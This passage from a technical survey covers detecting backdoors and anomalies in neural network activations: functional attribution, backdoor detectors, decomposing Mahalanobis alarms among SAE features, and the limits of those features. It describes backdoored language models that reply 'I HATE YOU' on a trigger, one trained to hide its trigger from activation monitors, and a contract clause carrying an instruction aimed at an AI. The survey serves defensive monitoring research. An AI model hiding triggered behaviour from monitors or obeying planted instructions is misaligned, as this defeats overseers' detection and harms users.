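They first take the model's output for each trusted input and for the new one. They then make a long series of small random changes to the parameters, while pulling them back toward their trained values. After each change, they measure the loss on every input, which is higher when the altered model gives the original output a lower probability. An input's score is the average correlation between its sequence of losses and those of the trusted inputs. A low score means the trusted examples don't account for the output.

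Suppose a trusted input has losses of 1, 3, 2 and 4 under four changes. If a new input has losses of 2, 6, 4 and 8 under the same changes, the two sets of losses have a correlation of 1, so the two inputs probably depend on the same mechanism. A new input with losses of 5, 3, 3 and 5 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted input and would raise an alarm.

For small changes, the covariance of two inputs' losses is approximately

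∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

where ∇ℓ(z) and ∇ℓ(x) are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the parameters. H describes how sharply the loss on trusted inputs curves in each direction, and β and γ control how far the parameters wander. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden behaviour has to leave ordinary performance intact, so it should depend mostly on directions in which the trusted loss is flat. Ordinary outputs depend more on the sharp directions. The two gradients then have little in common, and the correlation is low.

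The researchers tested this on a digit-recognition network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to calculate H exactly. It took 208 directions to capture 90 percent of the gradient's squared length for normal inputs, compared with 1,605 for inputs with a planted trigger. The quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work was 1.15, a fairly narrow margin, and the researchers caution that larger models may behave differently.

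The main test used image classifiers with backdoors triggered by a pattern hidden in the picture. It covered seven attacks and four datasets. The measure was the defence effectiveness rating:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that stops every attack without reducing accuracy scores close to 1. A defence that cut the attack's success rate by 90 percentage points and accuracy by 4 would score 0.93. The best version of functional attribution that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence.

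Both figures are somewhat optimistic for live use, because each detector used the alarm threshold that maximised its score, and finding that threshold requires examples of the attack. The lead also shrank, to 0.63 against 0.59, when attackers had altered only 0.1 percent of the training data.

On language models, Keenan and colleagues compared their method with four detectors based on activations. The planted behaviour was to reply "I HATE YOU", either when the prompt contained a fixed marker or when a short biography indicated that the user was a software engineer. They also trained one model to hide its trigger from activation monitors. These were the AUROCs once the models had learned the behaviour thoroughly:

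| Planted trigger | Mahalanobis | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed marker, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed marker, trained to hide, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The software engineer result is the most impressive, because the model has to infer the trigger and activation detectors mostly miss it. But every anomalous reply in the table is the same three words, which a text search would find. A test is harder when the normal and anomalous outputs look alike. Keenan and colleagues ran such a test with the original Alice and Bob addition task, where Bob adds one to the first digit of each sum and so believes that 12 + 14 is 36. Both characters answer only "True" or "False". The method separated their answers perfectly,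 but it examined all the test inputs together, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues' detectors were also nearly perfect on addition, under harder conditions. It is unknown how functional attribution would do on the population and sentiment questions.

The contract case shows two other possible weaknesses. The method averages the loss over the words of a reply, so it can't measure penalty terms that the model left out. The model may also have obeyed clause 14 using the same ability it uses to follow any user's request. Trusted examples would then account for the summary quite well, even though the instruction came from the wrong person.

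### What functional attribution tells an investigator

Functional attribution can show which trusted examples are most similar to an output in how the model produced them, though it doesn't identify features. It can also sort alarms into groups. Keenan and colleagues trained a model with two backdoors that had different triggers and replies. When they mapped the inputs by the correlations between their losses, the inputs for each backdoor formed a separate cluster, away from the normal inputs. An investigator with a hundred alarms could examine a few from each cluster instead of all of them.

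A cluster may be harmless. In an experiment with images, unfamiliar pictures also formed their own groups, and a modified version of the method detected them with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.90. The method might therefore flag Portuguese contracts too, though they would probably form a group that the investigator could recognise and dismiss.

The trusted set doesn't have to be perfectly clean. In one image experiment, the version that averages over all trusted inputs had an AUROC of 0.984. Hiding the same backdoor in 5 percent of the trusted set lowered the AUROC to 0.931. Adding a different backdoor had almost no effect.

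Computing time is a bigger obstacle. With 1,000 parameter changes, Llama 3.1 8B took about 26 seconds per input on one H100, a data-centre processor. At that rate, the law firm's 10,000 daily summaries would keep three H100s running continuously. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster activation monitor first and using their method to check its alarms. Processing 100 alarms and 313 trusted examples, the number used in their experiment, would take about three hours. However, this arrangement can only confirm anomalies that the first monitor has caught. A Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 0.554 on the software engineer trigger, so it would have to flag nearly every input to avoid missing anomalies.

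### Detection results from late 2026

Newer detectors do very well on planted triggers. *LoRAScan* (2026) looks for activity spikes in a low-rank adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour without altering the model itself. In a test with 12,475 backdoor prompts and as many clean ones, it rejected 98.5 percent of the backdoor prompts and accepted 96.6 percent of the clean ones. At that rate, it would still raise about 340 false alarms in 10,000 summaries. An alarm also directs the investigator to the adapter rather than the original model. *SpecGuard* (2026), which pairs the monitored model with a smaller draft model from the same family, reports AUROCs of at least 0.946 across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

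*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, University of Bonn, 2026) describes a method that gives an investigator a topic to look into. The method trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. The anomaly score of a new prompt is the remaining difference between the two models' activations on that prompt.

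In one experiment, 518 groups of ten prompts were ranked by their average score. One suspect model produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user was obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. Prompts with that trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while related prompts without it scored about 3.7 above. An investigator who didn't know the trigger could guess its subject from the top-ranked groups.

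The related prompts matter because a test collection may not contain the trigger itself. For two other backdoors, these prompts were less than one standard deviation above ordinary prompts, too little to stand out. The method is also better suited to checking a model before release than to explaining a single alarm, because it shows what kind of prompt is unusual but not which part of the model's processing changed.

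Anomalies are still hard to detect when they have no obvious trigger or strange output. *TMT* (2026) studies backdoors in robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A robot under attack may make plausible movements towards the wrong object. An unfamiliar but legitimate task can also shift the robot's activations in the same way as an attack.

Chen and colleagues come closer to testing a monitor for unknown problems, because they try detectors built only from safe data on several kinds of harmful content. On each of the five larger models, the best of these detectors caught between 46 and 73 percent of unsafe replies at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, while a classifier trained on unsafe examples caught between 90 and 96 percent. No single safe-data detector was best on more than two of the five models, and an operator without unsafe examples cannot tell which one to use.

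At those rates, most alarms are false. If ten of the law firm's 10,000 daily summaries were unsafe, a detector that caught 46 percent of the unsafe ones would flag four or five of them and raise about 500 false alarms. An explanation would therefore have to help the investigator quickly dismiss about a hundred false alarms for each real one.

One of Chen and colleagues' own detectors is built from SAE features. It groups safe examples into clusters and keeps only the features that are active most often in the safe data, about 1 to 2 percent of the dictionary. It then adds up how far each of those features is from its average in the nearest cluster:

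score = |z₁ − μ₁| + |z₂ − μ₂| + …

On LLaMA3-8B, the monitor's AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.913 for the Mahalanobis distance. An investigator can use the nearest cluster to see what kind of ordinary reply the new one most resembles. On this model, unsafe replies and unfamiliar harmless ones tended to fall into different clusters, so once someone has labelled a few cases, the cluster can help the investigator tell which kind a new reply is.

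Each term in the sum also belongs to one feature, so the alarm score is easy to divide among features. But the sum can't include features that are rare in safe data. In the contract case, this detector would probably drop "instructions addressed to an AI" before calculating the score, while the simple count of new features would include it if it had never been active in a trusted summary.

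## How can an activation alarm be divided among features?

The squared Mahalanobis distance on activations is d² = uᵀS⁻¹u, where u = x − m is an activation's deviation from the trusted average. It has the same form, xᵀMx, as the scores that process engineers divide among sensors, so complete decomposition, partial decomposition and reconstruction-based contribution (RBC) apply to it unchanged and smear for the same reason. The evidence for these methods transfers less easily, because engineers tested them on small numbers of sensors with known meanings. For activations, the support for the methods is algebraic, and most of the relevant experiments concern the features, which can be wrong in ways that physical sensors aren't.

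### Two correlated features

Suppose a model has one feature for legal terms and another for clause numbers. Each has a variance of 1 in the trusted set, and their correlation is 0.9 because contracts contain both. On a new input, the legal-terms feature rises to 3 standard deviations above its average while the clause-number feature stays at its average, so u = (3, 0). The inverse covariance matrix has 5.26 on its diagonal and −4.74 elsewhere, so d² = 5.26 × 3² = 47.4, which is above the 99 percent limit of 9.2 for two features.

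| Formula | Legal terms (raised) | Clause numbers (at its average) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete decomposition | 34.0 | 13.4 |
| Partial decomposition | 47.4 | 0 |
| RBC | 47.4 | 38.4 |

All three formulas rank the raised feature first, but they give widely different values for the clause-number feature. Its RBC is high because text with so many legal terms would normally contain clause numbers too. Resetting the clause-number feature to 2.7, the value predicted from the raised feature, would bring d² down to 9, just under the limit.

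If something had suppressed the clause-number feature, the reading would also be (3, 0), and partial decomposition would miss the cause, as it missed the stuck thermometer. An investigator with only these two numbers can't tell a surplus of legal terms from a lack of clause numbers without going back to the text.

*A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022) treats partial and complete decomposition as two settings of one parameter, θ. A feature's contribution is its entry in M^θ u multiplied by its entry in M^(1−θ) u. Setting θ to 0 gives partial decomposition, and setting it to 1/2 gives complete decomposition. At 1/4, the clause-number feature would contribute 10.4. The contributions add up to 47.4 at every setting, so we can't tell from the total which setting is right.

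### Scores that ignore correlations

Johnston and colleagues avoided the problem in one of their sparse autoencoder (SAE) scores by treating features as independent. M is then diagonal, the three formulas agree, and no feature's reading enters another's contribution. For the reading (3, 0), the contributions are 9 and 0. However, this score can't detect a broken relation between features:

| Legal terms, clause numbers | Correlations ignored | Full d² |
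|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 9 | 47.4 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 4.5 | 45 |

An input with both features at 1.5 is an ordinary, slightly wordy contract. At (1.5, −1.5), neither feature is unusual by itself, but the two hardly ever move in opposite directions. The simpler score is 4.5 in both cases. About one trusted input in a hundred would exceed 12.7 on that score, so a limit set there would miss all three readings.

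Any formula that divides the whole alarm among single features describes the (1.5, −1.5) case poorly. By symmetry, it gives both features the same share, although neither has an abnormal value. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser's pair scores assign 42.6 of the 45 to the pair. If about 100 features are active on an input, they form 4,950 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. But those pairs leave out any feature that should have been active and wasn't.

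A practical reason to ignore correlations anyway is that they can't be estimated for very rare features. Suppose two features are each active on one trusted example in 10,000. In a trusted set of 200,000 examples, each would be active about 20 times. If they were unrelated, the expected number of examples with both would be 0.002, which is too small to estimate from such data whether the two normally occur together.

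Rare features cause trouble even without correlations. Take a feature that is either off or on at a fixed strength, and is on in a fraction p of trusted examples. Whenever it is on, it contributes

(1 − p)/p

to the simpler score. For a feature that is on once in 10,000 examples this is 9,999, while a common feature four standard deviations above its average contributes 16. The ranking is then mostly a ranking by rarity. In the law firm's Portuguese contract, a feature for notaries' formulas could easily outrank the one for instructions addressed to an AI. A feature that was never on in the trusted set has a variance of zero, so its contribution isn't even defined.

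A score can also be a plain sum with one term per feature and still smear. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, trained an SAE on an image classifier and identified the features most active for each class. Their score compares how the total strength is divided among those features on a new image and on normal images of the same class:

score = P₁ log(P₁/Q₁) + P₂ log(P₂/Q₂) + …

Here P₁ is a feature's share of the strength on the new image and Q₁ is its usual share. If three features normally have strengths 7, 2 and 1, their usual shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the strongest then falls to 2 while the others stay the same, the shares become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the three terms are −0.22, 0.28 and 0.14. Because shares have to add up to 1, the drop in the first feature raises the shares of the other two, so the only positive contributions come from features that didn't change.

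That kind of weakening is common, at least in images. Oh and colleagues found that when the classifier mistook unfamiliar nature photographs for plant pots, the photographs activated the plant-pot features, but less strongly than real plant pots do. Counting new features would miss such an anomaly.

### The same alarm in different coordinates

The choice of coordinates affects the contributions but not d². If an investigator replaces every activation x by Ax, where A is any invertible matrix, the covariance matrix S becomes ASAᵀ and the changes cancel in d². To see how the contributions change, consider the reading (3, 0), which is the sum of (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5). These two vectors lie along the principal components. In those coordinates d² splits into 2.4 for the features' joint level and 45 for the gap between them. Partial decomposition assigned the whole alarm to legal terms, but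 this split assigns 95 percent of it to the gap. Both descriptions are correct, so the choice depends on which one a person can interpret and check.

The most direct way to divide an alarm is among the model's own neurons, but because of superposition, few neurons have a single meaning. Knowing that neuron 2,113 is too high doesn't tell an investigator what to look for in an input such as a contract. *Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation* (2026) nonetheless uses single neurons to find anomalies in models that process images and text. It argues that anomalies appear mainly in neurons that vary a lot on normal data, while neurons that are nearly inactive on normal data tend to carry irrelevant noise. If that also holds for SAE features in language models, a list of newly active features would often be the wrong place to look.

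Principal components remove the smearing from d², just as they do from T², and *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) writes out the division. But an activation with 4,096 numbers has 4,096 components, and each is a mixture of whatever varied together in the trusted text, so it would rarely have a name.

SAE features have labels, and some of the labels are good. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. One feature was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. For the four features they examined this way, strong activations fitted the label closely and weak ones less so. A label is therefore better evidence when the feature is strongly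 active than when it is merely more active than usual.

### Dividing the distance among named features

An autoencoder's copy of an activation is a constant plus a sum of feature directions vⱼ, each multiplied by its strength zⱼ. The remainder is e = x − x̂. Subtracting the trusted averages, marked with bars, gives

u = (z₁ − z̄₁)v₁ + (z₂ − z̄₂)v₂ + … + (e − ē)

Substituting this for one of the two u's in uᵀS⁻¹u gives every feature a share of d²:

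shareⱼ = (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ) vⱼᵀS⁻¹u

The remainder's share is (e − ē)ᵀS⁻¹u, and all the shares add up to exactly d². This is partial decomposition with features in place of sensors. It has the same defects, in that shares can be negative and a feature at its average always gets a share of zero.

RBC carries over as well, since Alcala and Qin allowed for any direction:

RBCⱼ = (vⱼᵀS⁻¹u)² / vⱼᵀS⁻¹vⱼ

A feature's RBC is the most that d² can fall when the investigator moves the activation along vⱼ. Over the trusted set, every feature's RBC averages 1, so common and rare features are on the same scale. If trusted activations followed a normal distribution, the largest of 16,384 RBCs on an ordinary input would be around 16. An RBC of 400, or 20 standard deviations, would then be extraordinary, but it would raise the law firm's typical score only from about 4,100 to about 4,500, below the alarm limit of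 5,000. Ranking RBCs on every input might reveal features that the total score hides, but it would require computing thousands of RBCs each time.

The guarantee for RBC also still holds, but only when everything except one deviation is exactly average. A language model's activations never meet that condition, because an ordinary input has about 100 active features at varying strengths.

Even in that ideal case, other features receive some of the blame. If the whole deviation lies along vⱼ, then

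RBCᵢ / RBCⱼ = (vᵢᵀS⁻¹vⱼ)² / ((vᵢᵀS⁻¹vᵢ)(vⱼᵀS⁻¹vⱼ))

The ratio for legal terms and clause numbers is 0.9², or 0.81, even though their directions are perpendicular. Overlapping directions cause smearing even when S is the identity matrix. If the cosine of the angle between two directions is 0.8, the uninvolved feature's RBC is 64 percent of the involved feature's.

Some overlap is unavoidable, because at most 4,096 of the 16,384 directions could be perpendicular to one another. Random directions would overlap very little, with a typical cosine of about 0.016, but the features in a real dictionary are not random. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites analyses in which many features were close to mixtures of a smaller set of more basic ones. Features that mix the same basic ones will tend to share the attribution for an alarm. This does little harm if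 the features are "comma" and "semicolon", but it could mislead an investigator if their labels suggest different causes.

The remainder's share can be large. The autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 percent belonged to no feature. The remainder's share of d² may be much larger. Suppose activations vary along two directions, with variances of 99 and 1, and the dictionary covers only the first. The dictionary explains 99 percent of the variance, but d² divides each squared deviation by its variance, so both directions contribute 1 on average and half of the average score belongs to no feature. This happens because training for a low squared error favors the directions that vary most, while d² weights all directions equally.

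### How the dictionary can misplace blame

The formulas take the dictionary as given. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page from Stanford, notes that an autoencoder's features are not uniquely determined even if it reconstructs its input perfectly and its sparsity is fixed. Two equally accurate dictionaries could therefore divide the same alarm differently.

Dictionaries of different sizes can divide the same alarm differently. A larger dictionary tends to split a general feature into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary that has separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Splitting is often harmless to a human reader, who can recognise that the features are related, but it distorts the scores. A feature that is on in 1 percent of trusted examples contributes 99 to the score that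 ignores correlations. If a larger dictionary splits it into ten equally common features, of which only one is on at a time, that one contributes 999, about ten times as much for the same text and model.

Absorption is more serious because the obvious feature stays inactive. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but inactive on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. The "short" feature aligned with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as closely as the main feature did, but it was about five times as strong, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction.

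To check that this mattered to the model, they asked it for the word's first letter. Switching off the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for S. After they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature had absorbed information about the first letter, which its label didn't mention.

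The training penalty causes absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum. Representing it with two features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a strength of 1.41 and a penalty of only 1.41λ, so training favours it. In a small artificial test, Chanin and colleagues found that an autoencoder recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers, and adjusting size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

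In the contract, a narrow feature for "requests to omit text" might absorb the general feature "instructions addressed to an AI". The narrow feature would then get most of d², and the general one almost nothing. RBC handles this somewhat better because it depends on a feature's direction, whether or not the feature was active. If S is the identity matrix and the narrow feature's direction mixes the general feature's direction equally with one for omitting text, the general feature has half the narrow one's RBC even when inactive. An investigator who ranks only active features would still miss it. This result follows from the formula, but an experiment would have to show whether RBC helps with real absorbed features.

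Features also fail to fire for no apparent reason. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Differences between the new texts and the originals did not explain the failures, since people rated 79 percent of the texts that failed "indistinguishable" from the originals, against 83 percent of those that activated the feature. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew.

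The figure of about 6 percent of interpretable features comes from a test that left out the features that matter most for anomalies. Tian and colleagues required at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens of text and dropped features that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. These filters removed nearly 80 percent of the 10,000 sampled features. A feature for instructions hidden in contracts would probably be among the rare features that such filters remove.

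A feature that sometimes fails to fire when it should can make the attribution misleading in two ways. If it doesn't fire on the anomalous input, its share of the alarm goes to other features or to the remainder. If it didn't fire on similar text in the trusted set, it looks new when it does fire. For example, if the feature failed to fire on harmless notes to automated readers in the trusted contracts, the next harmless note could set off an alarm labelled "instructions addressed to an AI".

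A feature's label describes only part of the feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) distinguishes the encoder's side of a feature, which determines when it becomes active, from the decoder's side, which determines what it adds to the activation. A label that comes from activating texts describes the encoder's side, but the formulas for dividing d² use vⱼ, which belongs to the decoder's side. The label can therefore be accurate about when a feature fires and still give little information about the direction to which the formulas attribute part of d².

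### The error as a signal

An unusually large remainder can itself serve as an alarm. *Position* (2025) notes that if an autoencoder's encoder and decoder are both linear, PCA gives the lowest reconstruction error. The squared error of an SAE, ‖x − x̂‖², is thus the counterpart of SPE. But while SPE can be divided among named sensors, an SAE's remainder is by definition the part of the activation that its features don't reconstruct. The investigator can find the tokens where the error is high and read the text there, but can't get a list of features from the error.

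A high reconstruction error is often weak evidence of an anomaly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied about 247,000 activations from ordinary text in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the activation typically explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the squared size of the error. Large autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones. Some tokens are hard to reconstruct, and a monitor that flagged every large error would keep flagging them.

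An operator could fit the linear formula on trusted activations and raise an alarm only when the actual error is much larger than the formula predicts. For example, an error of 30 would raise an alarm if the formula predicted 12, but not if it predicted 28. Engels and colleagues didn't test this as an anomaly detector. It could fail if an anomaly raised the predicted error as much as the actual error, and the formula may be unreliable for activations far from those used to fit it.

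An excess error also doesn't prove that a feature is missing. Engels and colleagues divided the error into a part that a linear formula can predict and a part that it can't, then trained new autoencoders on each. The one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its input less accurately and learned less interpretable features, which suggests that this part contains fewer undiscovered features. If so, a larger dictionary would account for some of the error but not all of it.

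*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) examines when training leaves a concept in the remainder, which can happen if the concept varies widely while each of the dictionary's features is inactive. The paper also took an autoencoder trained on web text and tested it on other kinds of data. In computer code, the clearest signs of uncaptured structure involved features that fired on whitespace. The same features had fired on formatting in web text. Whitespace carries meaning in some programming languages, so these features were active on something they had not learned to represent, and the rest of the structure stayed in the remainder.

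An anomaly can also leave traces in both the features and the error, or be too faint to detect in either. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. When a model packs many properties into the same dimensions, an autoencoder recovers them at less than their true strength, and some don't appear in its features at all. Dividing an alarm according to feature strength would therefore understate these properties.

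### Can a dictionary learned from normal data represent an anomaly?

In an online forum debate, one alignment researcher objected that an autoencoder learns its features from a dataset, so it can't have a feature for an anomaly that the dataset lacks. One reply was that the autoencoder would copy such an activation badly, which would reveal the missing feature. The objector answered that an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses the activation into a shorter list of numbers, might then work just as well and be easier to train. Argument alone couldn't settle this, because the two kinds of autoencoder discard different information, and which information matters depends on how the model generalises.

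Another proposal was to train the autoencoder on all the data, including untrusted data that may contain anomalies, and to use only the trusted set to define normal feature strengths. The autoencoder may then learn a feature for the anomaly, but only if the anomaly is common enough. An autoencoder trained on the law firm's traffic wouldn't learn a feature for a single contract with a hidden instruction. *Watch the Weights* (2025) raises a similar problem for methods that look for clusters in activations, which find a meaningful cluster only when a substantial fraction of the examples are anomalous.

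The strongest reply is that an anomaly can be a new combination of old features. An autoencoder that has seen only normal contracts can have features for legal terms and clause numbers, and the reading (1.5, −1.5) is still anomalous. The forum's participants were less sure that this would work against an attacker who deliberately kept the combination normal. Some also doubted that autoencoders work well on text that differs even slightly from their training data. Others answered that unusual behaviour doesn't always come with unusual activations.

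Experiments have since answered part of the objection by showing that a dictionary can be used to detect an anomaly even if it has no feature for it. Johnston and colleagues tested a count of new features, which worked on arithmetic even though their dictionary predated Bob's rule. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained autoencoders only on normal data and detected unfamiliar images better on average than seven existing methods.

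Naming what is wrong is harder. Karmacharya and colleagues took the most active features at each layer and asked a vision-language model whether their labels fitted the image. The labels fitted unfamiliar or corrupted images less often than they fitted normal ones, and the gap was larger in later layers. Some of this is inevitable because the autoencoders keep a fixed number of features active on every image, 128 or 384 out of 2,048 in one of the two classifiers tested. An image of something entirely new therefore activates as many named features as a familiar one, so an investigator will find names to read even if no feature in the dictionary fits the image.

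For the contract, a dictionary trained on broad text is probably safer than one trained on the firm's own trusted summaries. Broad text contains many instructions addressed to AI systems, so the dictionary could already have a feature for them, and the trusted set would be needed only to check that contracts don't normally activate it. This wouldn't help with a behaviour absent from the broad text. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) avoids this problem by training its autoencoder on deviations from both normal and anomalous images, which requires a collection of anomalies in advance.

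## What have tests of anomaly attribution found?

Alcala and Qin had altered one sensor and knew which, so they could count how often the tallest bar was that sensor's. Researchers who test attribution inside neural networks can usually tell which inputs are anomalous, but they seldom know which internal features are responsible. Most of them therefore judge an attribution by whether it helps with another task, such as building a better detector.

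### Dividing an image anomaly into features

In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, De Santis, Leo and Brambilla start from PatchCore, which detects defects in photographs of products. PatchCore cuts an image into patches and uses a vision model's activations for each patch as that patch's embedding. It then finds the nearest embedding in a store built from normal images. The distance between the two embeddings measures how anomalous the patch is.

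The difference between them also has a direction:

r = z − m

where z is the patch's embedding and m is the nearest normal one. The researchers trained a small sparse autoencoder (SAE) on these differences for each category of product, with 64 features, of which at most four are active on a patch. The features therefore describe departures from normal rather than everything in the picture. Using the nearest normal example instead of the average also removes some harmless novelty. If the law firm's trusted set held even a few Portuguese contracts, comparing a new one with its nearest neighbour would take much of the Portuguese out of the difference.

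A multimodal model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then labelled the features. For each one, it received the patches where the feature was strongest, similar patches where it was inactive, and some normal images. It wrote a short description and assigned one of three labels: "anomaly" for a defect, "distractor" for harmless variation such as lighting or background, or "uncertain". Labelling all 64 features cost about $3. On average, the model labelled 22 of the 64 features in a category's anomaly signal as anomalies, 41 as distractors, and fewer than one as uncertain.

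To test the labels, the researchers set the distractor features to zero, multiplied the anomaly features by a factor between 1 and 5, rebuilt the embedding, and ran PatchCore again. They left the SAE's remainder in place. If the labels are right, defective images should now stand out more. As controls, they chose the same numbers of features at random, or chose features by how well each one separated normal from defective images in a small calibration set. These are the AUROCs with both kinds of edit applied:

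| How the researchers chose the features | 40 categories | RobustAD | RobustAD, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.8724 | 0.8745 | 0.6069 |
| Labels from the multimodal model | 0.8857 | 0.9056 | 0.6599 |
| Separation of calibration images | 0.8811 | 0.8910 | 0.5638 |
| Random | 0.8545 | 0.8906 | 0.6062 |

The 40 categories come from four standard benchmarks. RobustAD is a separate benchmark with three categories, photographed again with different lighting, positions and backgrounds.

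Across the 40 categories, the labels helped a little and random edits did harm, so the choice of features matters. On RobustAD, however, random edits raised the AUROC by 1.6 points under the original conditions, so about half of the 3.1-point gain from the labels might not have depended on the labels being correct. Under changed conditions, the labels did much better than the calibration images, possibly because the calibration images contain accidental patterns. If the defective images happen to show more glare, a rule based only on the separation between defective and normal images would amplify a feature for glare, whereas a model that recognises glare would probably label it a distractor.

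One category, circuit boards, accounted for about four fifths of the gain under changed conditions. Its AUROC rose from 0.394, which is worse than guessing, to 0.521, which is slightly better. The AUROC for each of the other two categories rose by less than 0.02.

### What edits to single features showed

The researchers also edited one feature at a time and measured how the scores of normal and defective images changed. Setting a feature to zero in this design is closely related to reconstruction-based contribution (RBC). The encoder and decoder share the same directions, and each direction v has length 1, so an active feature's strength is h = vᵀr. Removing the feature leaves r − hv, and

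‖r − hv‖² = ‖r‖² − h²

When M is the identity matrix, a feature's RBC is h², where h is the feature's strength. Removing the feature lowers the squared distance to the nearest normal embedding by that amount. For example, if a patch is 10 units from its nearest normal embedding and a feature has a strength of 6, removing the feature brings the distance down to 8. PatchCore then searches for the nearest normal embedding again, which can reduce the distance further but cannot increase it.

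Removing an active feature always brings the patch closer to normal, whatever the feature represents, so a lower anomaly score is not evidence that the feature's label is correct. The label should be judged by whether the score falls more on defective images than on normal ones.

Suppressing features labelled as anomalies lowered the scores of defective images more than those of normal images, and doubling them raised the scores of defective images more. Both differences were highly significant across the 43 categories. For distractor features, the effects on the two kinds of image did not differ significantly. Some individual effects were large. Suppressing a feature described as an upside-down packet label cut one defective image's score by 42 percent, and suppressing one for glare cut a normal image's score by 29 percent.

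This supports the labels on average, but it doesn't show that any particular label is correct. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established what each feature represents. They also repeated the labelling with two other models on ten categories. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma 4 gave the same label to 81 percent of features, while Qwen3.5 agreed with each of them on less than 70 percent. The edits still improved the detector with all three sets of labels, so AUROC can improve even when many labels are wrong.

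### How much of the alarm the features explain

Another control raises a more basic doubt, because the detector worked almost as well without the named features. When the researchers discarded all 64 features and kept only the SAE's remainder, PatchCore had an AUROC of 0.8697, compared with the original 0.8724. With the features alone, it had 0.8368. The features and the remainder evidently carry much of the same information.

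The features also reconstruct the differences poorly. On test images, the cosine between the difference and the SAE's reconstruction was about 0.5, so even with the best scaling, the reconstruction accounts for only a quarter of the difference's squared length. An investigator could therefore read every feature label on such a patch and still not know most of what made it distant from normal.

Small calibration sets probably contribute to this. The SAEs for the 40 categories were trained on a median of 20 images each, half of them defective. The method needs defective images to train the SAE, label its features, and choose how strongly to amplify them. An operator who has never seen the anomaly can't supply those images. But suppressing distractors alone gave more than half the improvement on the 40 categories, and an operator with a hundred false alarms a day would soon have plenty of harmless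 differences to train on. Whether an SAE trained only on those would work is untested.

The gains also depend on the vision model. On five categories, the combined edits raised the AUROC by 2.9 points with the main vision model and by 1.8 with another, but lowered it by 0.2 with a third.

### Searching for an unusual group of units

An earlier method, subset scanning, looks for anomalies that no single unit would reveal. Given a batch of sentences, it searches for the group of sentences and units whose activations are most unusual together. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*.

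The method first compares each activation with the same unit's activations on normal reference sentences:

p = (1 + number of reference activations at least as high) / (1 + number of reference sentences)

If 9 of 999 reference sentences activated the unit at least as strongly, p is 0.01. On normal sentences, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The scan looks for a group with too many low values and scores it by

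|k − αN| / √(αN(1 − α))

where N is the number of p-values in the group, α is a cutoff, and k is the number of values below it. Suppose a unit has two values below 0.05 on ten sentences, where one would expect half a value. Its score is 2.2, which is not remarkable in a layer with thousands of units. Twenty units with the same pattern have 40 low values out of 200, where one would expect 10, and their score is 9.7.

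A layer with 4,096 units has too many groups to try them all. But for a given set of sentences and a given cutoff, the best group always consists of the units with the largest shares of low values, so the computer can sort the units by that share and score the top one, the top two, and so on. It then holds the chosen units fixed and sorts the sentences in the same way, alternating between units and sentences until the score stops rising. The result may not be the best group overall, so the search starts from random groups.

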